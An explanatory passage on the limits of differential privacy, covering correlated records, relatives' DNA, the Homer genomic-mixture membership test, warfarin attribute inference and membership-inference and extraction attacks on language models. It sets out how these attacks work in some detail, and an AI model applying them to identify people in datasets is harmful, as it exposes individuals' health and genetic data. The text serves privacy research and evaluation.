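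In 2023, however, Mühlhoff found large gaps in the European Union's rules on use. The EU's data protection law does not apply to anonymous data, so a platform can collect sensitive facts from users who agree, remove the identifying details, and train a model on the rest. The law generally treats the trained model as anonymous too, so the platform can sell it. The restrictions on automated decisions apply only to fully automated ones, and a company can avoid them by adding a human step. People also have weaker legal rights over inferences than over other personal data.

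Even where a rule exists, it is difficult to enforce. Mühlhoff points out that a company can label a prediction "insurance risk coefficient" instead of "likelihood to develop cancer". It can also build a model that outputs only "accept" or "reject", so the sensitive guess never appears where a customer or regulator could see it.

For these reasons, Mühlhoff wants the law to intervene while a company is accumulating the power to predict, and not only after it has used that power against someone. This is feasible for a model that one company holds, because a regulator can inspect it, restrict its sale or order its deletion. It would not help Alice, because anyone can read the smoking study and apply its result without a model. Nobody can withdraw what readers have already learned, so only rules on how people use the result could still protect her.

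## Can one person's data be separated from knowledge about a population?

The with-and-without comparison splits what an insurer learns about Alice into a small part from her record and a large part from everyone else's. The split is easy to make in the smoking study because the other 1,000 participants are strangers to her. It is harder if the others are her relatives, if there are only nine others, or if nobody else in the study has her condition.

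### The case for a clean line

A finding *generalises* if it holds in the population from which the researchers drew their sample, not only among the people they studied. Suppose the researchers published a rule that predicts lung disease for anyone whose date of birth and postcode match those of one of the 150 participants who had it. The rule would be right about all 150 but almost useless for anyone else, and it would reveal that each of them had the disease. Both problems arise because the rule consists of facts about individual participants rather than facts about smokers in general.

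In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), Dwork, Feldman and colleagues proved that differential privacy prevents this kind of failure. They were studying false discoveries rather than privacy. Analysts often choose each new test based on earlier results from the same data, so they can report patterns that exist only in that sample. The traditional correction requires them to account for every test they would have run if the data had been different, which is hard when they choose tests by judgement. A differentially private procedure avoids the problem because its output hardly depends on any one record.

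In a simple version of the argument, a procedure studies a sample that includes Alice and picks out a trait. If Alice is then swapped for a stranger from the same population, differential privacy ensures that the probability of picking any particular trait changes by at most a factor of e^ε. After the swap Alice is an outsider, so she is as likely to have the chosen trait as a random outsider is. Before the swap, she was therefore at most e^ε times as likely to have it as an outsider. The same applies to every participant, so on average the chosen trait is at most e^ε times as common in the sample as in the population. At ε = 0.1, if the chosen traits average 15% in the sample, they must average at least 13.6% in the population. The date-of-birth rule far exceeds this limit, since it matches 15% of participants and almost nobody else. *More General Queries and Less Generalization Error in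 Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015) gives stronger limits of this kind and extends them to more types of statistics.

Supporters of the with-and-without comparison can therefore claim that Alice's record makes little difference and that whatever a differentially private study finds is also roughly true of people who were never in it. But a finding can be roughly true of people outside a study and still reveal something about a person in it. "151 out of 1,001" is a good estimate of the rate among smokers, yet it revealed Alice's illness to the insurer that already had the other results. The swap also depends on Alice having no connection to the people who stay in the sample, which isn't the case if nine of them live with her.

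### Ten records in one household

Suppose a city publishes the number of residents with an infection, adding Laplace noise with ε = 0.1. Alice lives in a household of ten, and the infection spreads so easily that either all ten have it or none do. A reader knows this, considers both outcomes equally likely, and knows who outside the household is infected.

If Alice's infection were unrelated to her housemates', the published figure could raise the reader's belief that she is infected from 50% to about 52%. But their infections are linked, so the reader has to choose between a city with ten extra cases and a city with none. For a group of ten, the limit weakens to a factor of e^1, or 2.72, so the reader's belief can rise to 73%.

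If Alice refuses to take part, her nine housemates still provide a factor of e^0.9, or 2.46, and the reader's belief can rise to 71%. Her own record accounts for two of the 23 percentage points. She has almost nothing to complain about if we compare the results with and without her record, but it seems odd to describe the other 21 points as knowledge about a population when they came from the people she lives with.

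Ghosh and Kleinberg study this gap in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016). They use *inferential privacy* to mean a limit on the before-and-after change in odds. If people's records are independent, the limit is the same as for differential privacy. For Athena and her identical twin Adina, whose records always match, an ε of 0.1 gives an inferential limit of 0.2. Ghosh and Kleinberg also prove that when people's yes-or-no facts tend to go together, as they do with heredity and contagion, no differentially private method can expose a person more than the ordinary method of adding Laplace noise to a count does.

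An adversary who knows more does not always learn more. Tschantz and colleagues point out that researchers often test privacy against a "strong" adversary who knows every record except the target's, and assume that weaker adversaries must learn less. But someone who knows that Alice's nine housemates are infected already knows that she is too, so they learn nothing about her from the city's figure. A reader who knows less about the household can become 73% sure that she is infected after seeing the same figure.

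*Balancing Privacy and Utility in Correlated Data* (Lange, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues, 2025) shows that the problem can be nearly as serious for weakly correlated records as for near-perfect matches like these. If records come in separate groups of up to m linked people, the limit weakens from ε to mε, and no better general limit exists even if the correlation coefficient (a standard measure of how closely two quantities move together) is close to zero. The proof uses a pair of records like the following. Suppose one person in 10,000 has a rare condition, one brother in 100 has a milder one, and 99% of people with the rare condition have a brother with the milder one. The coefficient is only about 0.1, because the rare condition hardly ever occurs, so a publisher that checked only the coefficient would badly underestimate the risk. At ε = 0.1, a release can multiply the odds that someone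 has the rare condition by up to 1.219, compared with 1.221 for identical twins.

### Relatives' DNA

Relatives share DNA, so one person's genetic record can help identify another. Yaniv Erlich and colleagues studied a consumer database holding the DNA of 1.28 million people in their 2018 paper, *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*. They estimated that about 60% of searches for an American of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Third cousins share only a pair of great-great-grandparents, but a searcher can combine the match with family trees, ages and places to work out who the person is. Police in California had used this method to identify the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer, a few months before the paper appeared. Erlich and colleagues calculated that a database covering 2% of a population could provide a third-cousin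 or closer match for nearly everyone in that population.

Differential privacy would not permit this kind of search service, because a single cousin's upload decides whether a match appears. That would protect the cousin's upload, but it wouldn't give the person being sought any say over what relatives disclose by other means. Some disclosures about one person are inevitably also about a relative. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Privacy*, give the example of someone who says "I am an identical twin". This true statement about the speaker also reveals the sex and much of the genetic make-up of a sibling who said nothing.

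### When the population is ten people

Statistics about a small group can reveal its members' individual data, even if the members are unrelated. Countries publish exact election results, and hardly anyone thinks this threatens the secrecy of the vote. Damien Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, attributes this confidence to the assumption that any realistic attacker is uncertain how other people voted. That assumption is safe with millions of voters, and the total reveals almost nothing about any one of them. But if a committee of ten votes unanimously, the total reveals all ten votes. Ziller and colleagues make the same point about secret ballots in general.

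Adding noise helps less than one might expect. If the committee publishes its number of yes votes with an ε of 1, the noise typically shifts the count by a vote or two. When a reader who thought every total from 0 to 10 equally likely sees a published figure of 10, their belief that Alice voted yes rises from 50% to 94%. If the committee had counted her vote as a blank and published the same figure, the reader's belief would have risen to 86%. So most of what the reader learned about Alice came from her colleagues' votes, just as most of what the insurer learned came from other smokers. An ε of 0.1 would protect her much better, but the noise would typically be larger than the number of people on the committee.

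A pattern among ten colleagues is nearly a fact about each of them, unlike a pattern among a thousand smokers, which is a fact about smoking. No particular number separates the two, and research findings can shift from describing a population to describing individuals as they become more detailed. In a 2017 summary of their paper, Ghosh and Kleinberg imagine that the smoking study comes with a machine learning model that predicts a smoker's cancer risk from age, diet, lifestyle and family history. Such a model might contain more than a thousand decision trees (branching sequences of questions about the person). A branch near the end of one of those trees may describe only three participants, even though the study's main finding describes all smokers.

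### When one record is the only evidence

A 2020 result by Vitaly Feldman, who had helped prove that differentially private findings generalise, makes it harder to separate one person's data from knowledge about a population. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* considers data with a "long tail", in which a large share of cases belong to types that are each very rare. A model may see a type only once in training, and one example isn't enough to show whether it is a one-off or the first of many similar cases. Feldman proves that under these conditions a model has to memorise such examples to come close to the best possible accuracy.

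Suppose a hospital trains a diagnostic model on 10,000 patients. Each of 2,000 rare conditions has its own recognisable signs and affects one patient in 10,000. For simplicity, assume each condition appears exactly once in the training data. Forgetting one of these patients would lower the model's accuracy on future patients by only a hundredth of a percentage point. Forgetting all 2,000 would leave it unable to recognise the conditions of a fifth of future patients.

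Differential privacy keeps a model from learning much about a condition that appears in only one patient's record. If a model chooses among 100 possible diagnoses and its training data has no cases of a certain condition, its chance of diagnosing that condition correctly might be 1%. Adding one patient's record can multiply that chance by at most e^ε, which raises it to at most 1.1% at ε = 0.1 and 2.7% at ε = 1. To reach 90%, the hospital would need an ε of at least 4.5.

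This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which guarantees only that a private model does about as well on new patients as on the ones it trained on, not that it does well. The memorising model's accuracy on its training data would overstate its accuracy on new patients, but it would still diagnose more new patients correctly than the private model.

For some rare diseases, one patient's record is both private information about that patient and the only evidence about everyone else with the disease. Under differential privacy, what researchers learn from that record doesn't count as knowledge about the population, because they couldn't have learned it without that patient. Defenders of this distinction can reply that it classifies the case correctly, since the diagnosis does depend on a single person. That is true, but the other patients who would have benefited from the diagnosis are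 left without it.

Collecting more data can reduce the conflict. If 45 patients had the condition, their records could together multiply the model's chance by up to e^4.5 at ε = 0.1, enough to raise it from 1% to 90%. The same multiplication exposed Alice's household, and the definition doesn't distinguish patients with the same disease from members of the same family.

### Protecting against known links

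Several researchers have tried to add that distinction by building assumptions about links into the definition. Kifer and Machanavajjhala, whose simpler impossibility theorem appeared earlier, proposed a general framework called *Pufferfish*. The publisher lists pairs of statements that readers should be unable to tell apart, such as "Alice is infected" and "Alice is healthy", along with one or more models of how the data might have arisen. Under every model, each possible release must satisfy

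Pr[release | Alice is infected] ≤ e^ε × Pr[release | Alice is healthy],

and the same with the two statements exchanged. Each side averages over everyone else's records as they would probably be in that case. If the publisher's model includes the household's shared infection, the first probability assumes ten cases and the second assumes none. The publisher then needs ten times as much noise, with a standard deviation of about 141 cases instead of 14. A city of a million people could accept that. In a study of 1,001 people it would shift the published rate by about 14 percentage points, enough to hide the difference between smokers and everyone else.

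Yang, Sato and Nakagawa introduced *Bayesian differential privacy*, a version of Pufferfish that covers adversaries who know any number of the other records, from none to all. *Optimal Local Bayesian Differential Privacy over Markov Chains* (2022) explains the motivation with a record of Alice's movements. Ordinary differential privacy for single time steps ensures that someone who knows where she was at every moment but one will learn little about that moment. Most people would also want protection from someone who knows much less about their day. Bayesian differential privacy reduces to the ordinary kind when records are independent. *Composition Properties of Bayesian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves that it keeps several useful features, including a predictable limit on the total privacy loss from repeated releases. Lange and colleagues say Pufferfish can't generally offer such a limit.

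The publisher still has to decide which links to protect against. Lange and colleagues show that protecting against every conceivable link would make the results too inaccurate to be useful. At ε = 1, any method that did so could keep its errors within half the full range of possible answers only by accepting a failure rate of about 27% or more. If it reported that half a town was infected, readers who wanted 90% confidence couldn't rule out that nobody was, or that everybody was.

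If the publisher knows only the size of the linked groups, the error grows in proportion to that size. Lange and colleagues therefore looked for limits that require less error when the publisher also knows the pattern of the links. They tested these limits on Francis Galton's nineteenth-century records of family heights, on IQ scores of gifted children and their parents, and on readings from one home's electricity meter and one person's activity tracker.

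| Data | Linked records | Limit from group size alone | Limit using the pattern of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family heights | up to 3 | 3ε | about 1.85ε |
| Family IQ scores | 2 | 2ε | about 1.45ε |
| Electricity use, high or low | 731 | 731ε | about ε + 6 |
| Activity, moving or still | 17,568 | 17,568ε | about ε + 8 |

For the family data, the publisher can add meaningfully less noise than the group-size limit requires, and the protection can still be strong. For the electricity and activity data in the last two rows, the publisher can add far less noise than that limit requires, but under this method the Bayesian limit can't go below about 6 for electricity or 8 for activity, however much noise the publisher adds. A limit of 8 allows an adversary's odds about a single reading to change by a factor of nearly 3,000.

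Pufferfish and Bayesian differential privacy can also require too much computation. According to *Correlated-Sequence Differential Privacy* (2025), choosing the right noise for either one is NP-hard (believed to need impractical amounts of computing time as problems grow), which has limited existing versions to very small releases. Lange and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the noise in existing methods, but only for the patterns their theorems cover.

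Ghosh and Kleinberg ask how much inferential privacy a given publishing method provides. They measure one record's influence on another by how much changing the first could alter the probabilities for the second, with all other records fixed. If the influences on each person total at most 1 − δ, an ε-differentially private release has an inferential limit of at most 2ε/δ. (This δ is not the allowance for failure in relaxed differential privacy.) With a total influence of 0.5 and an ε of 0.1, the limit is 0.4, so a release can change the odds of a claim about Alice by a factor of at most 1.5. With a total of 0.9, the factor is at most 7.4. The theorem gives no limit once the total reaches 1. Alice's household is far beyond that point, because any one housemate's infection status determines everyone else's.

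Near that point, in some large networks of linked people, a tiny increase in ε can cause a huge increase in what a reader can infer about one of them. Ghosh and Kleinberg show that their equations match those for magnets, which can also change state suddenly when conditions vary slightly. A regulator who set ε by trial and error might see no sign of trouble until just before that increase.

Deleting data raises the same difficulty as publishing it, because related entries can reveal the one that was removed. Honouring one person's request can therefore mean deleting data that nobody asked to remove. Massny, Bitar and colleagues (2026), in *The Right to Be Forgotten under Correlation*, consider a sequence of yes-or-no entries, such as activity readings, in which someone has asked for one entry to be deleted. In one of their test cases, a "no" is followed by a "yes" 1% of the time, and a "yes"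 by another "yes" 20% of the time. A "yes" immediately after the gap multiplies the odds that the deleted entry was also a "yes" by 20. A "yes" four places after the gap raises those odds by only about 10%. The best method they find for handling entries one at a time blanks every entry nearest the gap. Further out, it always blanks the more revealing value and sometimes blanks the other, so that a blank doesn't reveal which value it replaced. Beyond that, it keeps every entry.

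### Which links should count?

All these repairs have the same problem, because the smoking study also depends on a link between records. To a reader who doesn't know how common lung disease is among smokers, each participant's result is evidence about every other smoker, including Alice. If a publisher using Pufferfish included this uncertainty in its models, it would have to hide the smoking finding for the same reason it hid the household's infection.

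A publisher who wants to protect the household and still publish the finding has to treat what Alice shares with her nine housemates as private and what she shares with millions of smokers as public. That may well be the right decision, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics. It depends on a judgement that shared information belongs to a household in a way that it doesn't belong to millions of smokers.

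*Coupled-worlds privacy* requires the publisher to state explicitly which part of the data it wants to protect, and to show that someone without that part could have produced nearly the same release. If the protected part is Alice's record, the release may reveal whatever a reader can infer about her from her nine housemates' data. If it is the whole household's data, that inference is not allowed, but the smoking finding still is. Like Pufferfish, the definition requires the publisher to make assumptions about what adversaries believe. Desfontaines warns that existing definitions for adversaries with partial knowledge have fundamental flaws when records are correlated, and proposes an additional condition to fix them.

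### The causal reply

Defenders of differential privacy argue instead that correlation never broke the guarantee. Zhao (2019) doubts this in *Relations Among Different Privacy Notions*. Kasiviswanathan and Smith's imaginary game blanks Alice's record and leaves the others unchanged. Zhao objects that if records are correlated, changing hers might also change the others, so the game may not work well.

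Tschantz and colleagues respond to objections of this kind by distinguishing a person's real condition from the entry that records it. They imagine a woman called Ada and her son Byron, who are considering joining a survey about a genetic disease. If Ada's genes had been different, Byron's might have been too, and both of their entries would have changed. The effect on the survey's output could then be as large as 2ε allows. But if someone altered only Ada's entry, Byron's would stay as it was, and the effect could be no larger than ε allows. Using the notation *do* for setting a value by hand, they write the guarantee as

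Pr[output | do(Ada's entry = d)] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output | do(Ada's entry = d′)].

This limit holds for any population, however closely related its members are. If it holds for every possible population, it is equivalent to differential privacy with the same ε. But a limit on what an observer could conclude from *learning* Ada's entry requires further assumptions, because her entry is also evidence about Byron's.

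An effect can also be evidence about its cause, even though changing the effect would not change the cause. Giving Byron the disease would not give it to his mother, but finding out that he inherited it would reveal something about her. Differential privacy limits how much contributing one person's data can affect the results. The results can still be strongly associated with facts about that person, so a reader may learn a good deal about Ada from a survey even if her own entry hardly affected the results.

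The same distinction applies to Alice's household. Altering her form changes the count by one and the probability of any published figure by a factor of at most 1.105. If she had really caught the infection, all ten forms would have changed, and the factor could have been as high as 2.72. Both factors are correct, but only the first describes the effect of her decision whether to fill in the form.

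This settles the technical dispute in favour of differential privacy. Differential privacy does not assume independent records or an adversary who knows all the records but one, although some papers claim it does. A publisher can make the promise to twins as honestly as to strangers. Critics are still right that the promise covers less than many participants would expect. Tschantz and colleagues accept that differential privacy protects only what McSherry calls secrets *from* you, not secrets *about* you. Alice's infection is a secret about her that nine other people can reveal. The causal guarantee is a good answer if she wants to know whether taking part will expose her, but to know whether the survey will expose her, she needs the inferential limit, and therefore some knowledge of how her records are linked to other people's.

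The causal reading also assumes that each person's entry is clearly their own. If one adult fills in a form for a household of ten, that adult's decision affects ten records, and an ε of 0.1 per record understates its effect. The publisher could treat the household as a single participant and apply the ε of 0.1 to all ten records together. This would give Alice the stronger protection without any assumptions about how the infection spreads, but it would require ten times the noise.

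That works for households because each person usually belongs to only one, but families overlap. Ada's third cousins have third cousins of their own, most of whom are not related to her. The group limit that Lange and colleagues prove requires groups that don't overlap, so a publisher of genetic statistics would have to divide the family tree into separate groups, and people in different groups would still share DNA.

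## How much does membership add in practice?

An experiment can measure how much a person's own record adds to what others learn about them. The researcher tries the same inference on members of a dataset and on similar people outside it, then subtracts the second success rate from the first. Suppose an adversary who has read the smoking study guesses who has lung disease, and is right about 86% of the participants and 85% of comparable smokers who never took part. Membership accounts for one percentage point. The other 85 don't show much skill, because guessing that every smoker is healthy would be right just as often.

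Dwork, Smith and colleagues, in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*, describe a formal test of whether an adversary can tell members from non-members at all. The target is either "in", meaning someone picked at random from the dataset, or "out", meaning a new person drawn from the same population. The adversary sees the release and the target's data and has to say which. The measure of success is

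Pr[adversary answers "in" | target is in] − Pr[adversary answers "in" | target is out].

In *membership inference*, an adversary tries to work out who took part in a dataset. A score of 1 means the adversary is always right, and a score of 0 means the release doesn't help the adversary. Dwork and colleagues discuss the smoking example under the heading "The Attack that Isn't".

Both experiments produce averages, so they can miss a leak that is rare but severe, such as the procedure that published one random participant's full record. Dwork and colleagues have often heard people defend weak protections by saying "only a few people will be hurt", but that does not help the people who are hurt.

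### Finding one person in a pool of DNA

Geneticists look for the causes of a disease by comparing people who have it with people who don't, at hundreds of thousands of positions where human DNA commonly varies. Until 2008, many of them published the frequency of each variant in each group, assuming that an average over hundreds of people hid every individual. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008) showed that it didn't in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*. They were looking for a way to tell, for forensic purposes, whether a particular person's DNA is present in a sample from many people.

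Everyone has two copies of most of their DNA, so a person's own frequency for a given variant is 0, 0.5 or 1. Call this Y. Let M be the variant's frequency in the mixture and Pop its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each position, Homer and colleagues compute

D = |Y − Pop| − |Y − M|.

D is positive if the person is closer to the mixture than to the reference population. Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.40 in the reference population and 0.41 in the mixture. Someone with two copies of it gets 0.60 − 0.59, or +0.01, while someone with none gets 0.40 − 0.41, or −0.01. Neither figure means much by itself. The test combines all s positions into one number:

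T = average of D ÷ (standard deviation of D ÷ √s).

For an outsider, the positive and negative values roughly cancel. A member's DNA shifts every frequency in the mixture slightly towards their own, so their values tend to be positive. In a mixture of n people, this shift is on the order of 1/n at each position, while chance differences between the mixture and the population are on the order of 1/√n. Averaging over s independent positions shrinks the chance differences by a factor of √s, so a member's T should be around √(s/n). With 1,000 people and 50,000 positions, that is about 7, which an outsider would almost never reach by chance. In simulations using the genetic data of 1,423 people, Homer and colleagues likewise found that 50,000 positions were enough to detect someone who had supplied a thousandth of the DNA.

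They then mixed real DNA. Two mixtures contained DNA from 41 and 47 people, and they diluted these with DNA from another 184 people. In every mixture of more than 40 people, the test scored 1 on the measure above, identifying all the members and no outsiders, even when each member had contributed well under 1% of the DNA.

The reference population is the control in this experiment, and a poorly matched one would make the results unreliable. If everyone in the mixture had Scandinavian ancestry and the reference population was Italian, any Swede would look closer to the mixture, whether or not they were in it. Homer and colleagues used people from the same ancestral group who were not in the mixture. Relatives still caused errors in the two-person mixtures, where they scored about midway between members and unrelated outsiders. The test could therefore detect that a person was in the mixture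 using only a parent's DNA. For the same reason, a member's mother can't be treated as a clear non-member, even if nobody ever collected a sample from her.

The test works because the published frequencies describe the sample. Dwork and colleagues point out that the true frequencies for the whole population would be more useful for most purposes and would reveal nothing about who had taken part. But researchers have only their sample, and adding noise to its frequencies does not necessarily hide the members. The survey describes a later attack that needs just one stranger's DNA for comparison. It tests whether the target resembles the published figures more than the stranger does. If the noise shifts each frequency by α on average, and the study covers enough positions, the attack can trace on the order of 1/α² members, or about 100 people when α is 0.1. Publishing exact frequencies for a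 random subsample with the same accuracy would expose roughly as many. The number of positions needed grows with the square of the number of participants, so a publisher with many participants and few positions can still combine useful accuracy with strong protection.

### The withdrawal of public data and its partial reversal

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American medical research, removed the summary files of individual studies from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper was published, according to an NIH background note (2008). NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) explains that somebody who already had a person's detailed genetic data could use the published frequencies to tell whether that person was in the group with the disease or the group without it. The Wellcome Trust in Britain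 and the Broad Institute in Massachusetts also withdrew data, according to The Scientist's *NIH reins in genome access*. The article quotes David Craig, the paper's senior author, as saying that NIH took the matter very seriously "even though it really sounds kind of farfetched".

Researchers could still apply for the files, but American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back* reported fears that this extra step would delay or prevent some studies of disease, even though the risk to any donor seemed very small.

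Ten years later NIH reopened most of the summary results. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, explained that NIH knew of nobody who had been matched to a study this way, except in researchers' demonstrations. Journals had also kept publishing summary results throughout. Studies of isolated populations and of rare or stigmatising traits could keep their restrictions. Institutions had until 1 May 2019 to ask for a study to be treated as sensitive, and results from the other studies became open (NIH, *Genomic Summary Results (GSR) Update FAQs*, 2019).

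NIH had changed its view of how likely anyone was to use the test and how much harm they could do. Nothing in the reversal suggests that the test had stopped working. An adversary needs the target's genome to use it and can already learn a good deal from that genome, although membership of a disease group may add a diagnosis that the genome doesn't contain. The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an insurer that matched an applicant to a study would have no reason to announce it.

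NIH still distinguishes summary results from other genetic data. NIH (2025) proposes requiring controlled access for individuals' genomic data but says summary results typically should not be controlled. NIH has been more cautious about AI. Its *Protecting Human Genomic Data When Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits researchers from sharing generative models they have trained on controlled genomic data, pending further guidance.

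Differential privacy offers a way to publish some results without choosing between open and closed access. Yamamoto and Shibuya (2021), in *More practical differentially private publication of key statistics in GWAS*, applied it to P-values, which measure how surprising an observed link between a variant and a disease would be if there were no real connection. The P-values that matter are so small that adding ordinary noise to them would hide their true size, so Yamamoto and Shibuya add noise to their logarithms instead. For one common test, a single participant can change the base-10 logarithm by at most about 0.87. At ε = 1, the published figure for a P-value of one in 100 million would typically be within a factor of ten or twenty of the true value, which is close enough to be useful. But each published result adds to the total ε, so a study can't publish half a million results this way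 and still promise its participants much privacy.

### Inference that works almost as well on outsiders

The DNA test checks only whether a person took part. Many later experiments have tested attribute inference, where a missing control is much more misleading because an adversary can succeed even if nothing leaks from the target's record.

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose varies up to tenfold between patients, partly because of two genes. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke, and too much can cause uncontrolled bleeding. An international consortium had published a formula that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height and other details. Fredrikson and colleagues used the formula to infer a patient's genes from the dose. An adversary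 who knows the patient's actual dose and some background facts tries each possible version of a gene, and favours versions that are common and for which the formula predicts something close to the actual dose.

The researchers built their model from the records of 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for testing. For one gene, the adversary could guess a patient's version correctly 58% of the time, compared with 36% for somebody who knew only how common each version was. A model trained specifically to predict the gene did only about 5 points better than the adversary. The researchers concluded that dosing models put patients' genetic privacy at risk.

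The attack was only about 4 points more accurate for patients whose records had gone into the model than for patients whose records had not.

| What the attack is compared with | Gap in accuracy | What the gap measures |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing from how common each version of the gene is | up to 22 points better | What the model adds to that knowledge |
| A model trained to predict the gene | about 5 points worse | How much of the pattern the attack missed |
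| The same attack on patients outside the training data | about 4 points better | What membership adds |

McSherry objected in a 2016 blog post that the study had measured inference, not leakage. OpenDP's *cs208 annotated bibliography* lists the post as a response to inference attacks on machine learning. The objection applies to most of the 22 points, because the link between a patient's genes and their dose is a fact about human biology that the consortium would have found without any one patient's data.

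It doesn't fit the last 4 points, which Fredrikson and colleagues themselves describe as a leak about the patients in the training data. But if the researchers tested each patient once, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 2 points between groups of these sizes, so a gap of 4 is suggestive but not conclusive.

Fredrikson and colleagues then trained versions of the model with differential privacy. At an ε of 1 or less, the adversary could no longer predict the genes accurately, and did no better on members than on outsiders. But in simulated clinical trials, models with an ε of 5 or less dosed patients so poorly that their risk of death or another serious outcome was up to 1.26 times the risk under standard care, where every patient starts on the same dose. The researchers found no ε that both protected the genes and kept patients safe.

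This is a real problem for anyone who wants to use such a model, but it isn't a fair test of differential privacy, which is meant to remove the gap between members and outsiders. The noise damaged the link between genes and doses, which removed the larger gap too and led to the bad doses. With far more patients, the researchers could have used the same ε and kept the link intact. The model would then have prescribed well, and the adversary could have guessed the genes of members and outsiders about equally often. Fredrikson and colleagues knew that differential privacy was not designed to hide such facts, but they tested it because others had recommended it for that purpose.

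### Comparing an attack with ordinary guesswork

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) uses a different baseline, imputation. Statisticians have long used this method to fill gaps in survey data, estimating a missing answer from the person's other answers and the patterns in similar records. If an adversary could have estimated the target's secret this way without seeing the model, the model has not helped the adversary learn it.

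Jayaraman and Evans compared imputation with several published attacks on models trained on census and Texas hospital data. These were *black-box* attacks, in which the adversary can give the model inputs and see its outputs but can't look inside it. Imputation beat three of the attacks, and even a crude baseline beat those three in three of the four settings. A fourth attack did about as well as imputation, and the evidence suggested that it succeeded mainly because it included an imputation step. Jayaraman and Evans concluded that, by the usual measures, these attacks added no significant risk. They also developed attacks that examine a model's internal workings and extract more meaningful information, so the black-box result does not show that the models are safe.

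Comparing an attack with imputation shows what the release adds to what the adversary could already work out, as in the before-and-after comparison. Comparing members with outsiders shows what the person's own record adds, as in the with-and-without comparison. The warfarin model could fail the first test and nearly pass the second. An adversary with no other data linking genes to doses would learn a great deal from the model about every patient, whether or not that patient was a member.

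The comparison with outsiders is especially important for synthetic data, artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Organisations often share this data believing that it contains nobody's real record. *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022) introduces Anonymeter, a free software tool that attacks synthetic data to measure the three risks that anonymisation has to address under existing privacy law: singling out one real person, linking separate records that belong to the same person, and inferring an unknown fact about someone.

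Anonymeter runs each attack on people whose records went into the generator and on people whose records the tester held back, then subtracts the success rate for the second group. Suppose the adversary guesses the incomes of 40% of the first group and 37% of the second. The tool counts only the extra success as a leak. Without the subtraction, a tester would report a risk of 40%, and would rate random numbers as the safest data and the synthetic data that best preserved the real relationships between income and other attributes as the riskiest.

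However, the subtraction measures one attack's average success, so it can't show that data are safe. A better attack, or the same attack on a more unusual person, might reveal more.

### Badly matched outsiders in tests of language models

Researchers have disagreed about whether an adversary can tell which texts a large language model was trained on. The adversary usually looks at how well the model predicts a text, since models tend to predict text from their training data better. But some texts, such as standard legal notices, are easy to predict anyway, so the adversary also needs to know how well the model would have predicted the text without training on it.

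Several teams reported good results from tests that used texts published before the model's training cutoff as members and texts published after it as non-members. A common measure of success is the AUC, the probability that an attack gives a higher score to a random member than to a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5, and the attacks scored about 0.8 in these tests.

But older and newer texts also differ in other ways. An adversary can tell, without using the model, that a news article about an election held after the cut-off date wasn't in the training data. Comparing older texts with newer ones is the same mistake as comparing a Scandinavian mixture with an Italian reference population. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) notes that the mismatch between the texts undermines the reported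 results, and that such attacks often barely beat guessing in properly controlled tests.

Hayes and colleagues tested whether the attacks had been too weak or the task was too hard. They avoided the problem of dates by training each model on a random half of a fixed collection of web texts, so that members and non-members differed only by chance. The largest collection contained 100 million texts, about a thousand times more than earlier studies of this kind had used.

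Their attack takes a lot of computation. For each model they attacked, the researchers trained 128 *reference models* on other random halves of the same collection. About half of these were trained on any given text, so the researchers could compare two sets of scores for how well a model predicts that text, one from models trained on it and one from the rest. They then checked which set the attacked model's score fitted better. In all, they trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

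| How the researchers trained the model | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, standard amount of text for the size | 10 million | 0.592 |
| One pass, standard amount | 85 million | 0.699 |
| One pass, standard amount | 302 million | 0.689 |
| One pass, standard amount | 489 million | 0.547 |
| One pass, standard amount | 1,018 million | 0.553 |
| One pass over the full set | 44 million | 0.620 |
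| Two passes over half of the set | 44 million | 0.744 |
| After the first of ten passes | 140 million | 0.573 |
| After the tenth pass | 140 million | 0.797 |

The attack clearly works, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in ordinary training, where a model sees each text once. Repeating texts during training made the models much easier to attack. Larger models were not always more exposed when the amount of text grew with model size, but with the text fixed at about 8.3 million examples, attacks succeeded more often on larger models.

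Under the strict version of differential privacy, no attack can have an AUC above e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε), which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1 and 0.731 at ε = 1. The highest score from ordinary training, 0.699, is about the limit for ε = 0.84. This doesn't mean the models had that level of protection, because an AUC averages over all the texts, while differential privacy has to limit the risk for the most exposed one.

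Predictions about individual texts were also unstable. For many texts, the chance of correctly recognising a member was close to 50%, and retraining the model with the texts in a different order could reverse the prediction. Longer texts, and texts that the model saw late in training, tended to be easier to recognise. An adversary who couldn't train 128 reference models would probably do worse, so Hayes and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for attacks that use less compute in the same setting. However, their models were small by current standards, and repeating the experiment on one of today's leading models would mean training it more than a hundred times.

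### How much text can an adversary extract?

Knowing that a model has seen a text is different from getting the text out of it. In an *extraction* test, the researcher gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their attack rated most likely to be in the training data of a 140-million-parameter model, and 713 of them were. They gave the model a text's first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly.

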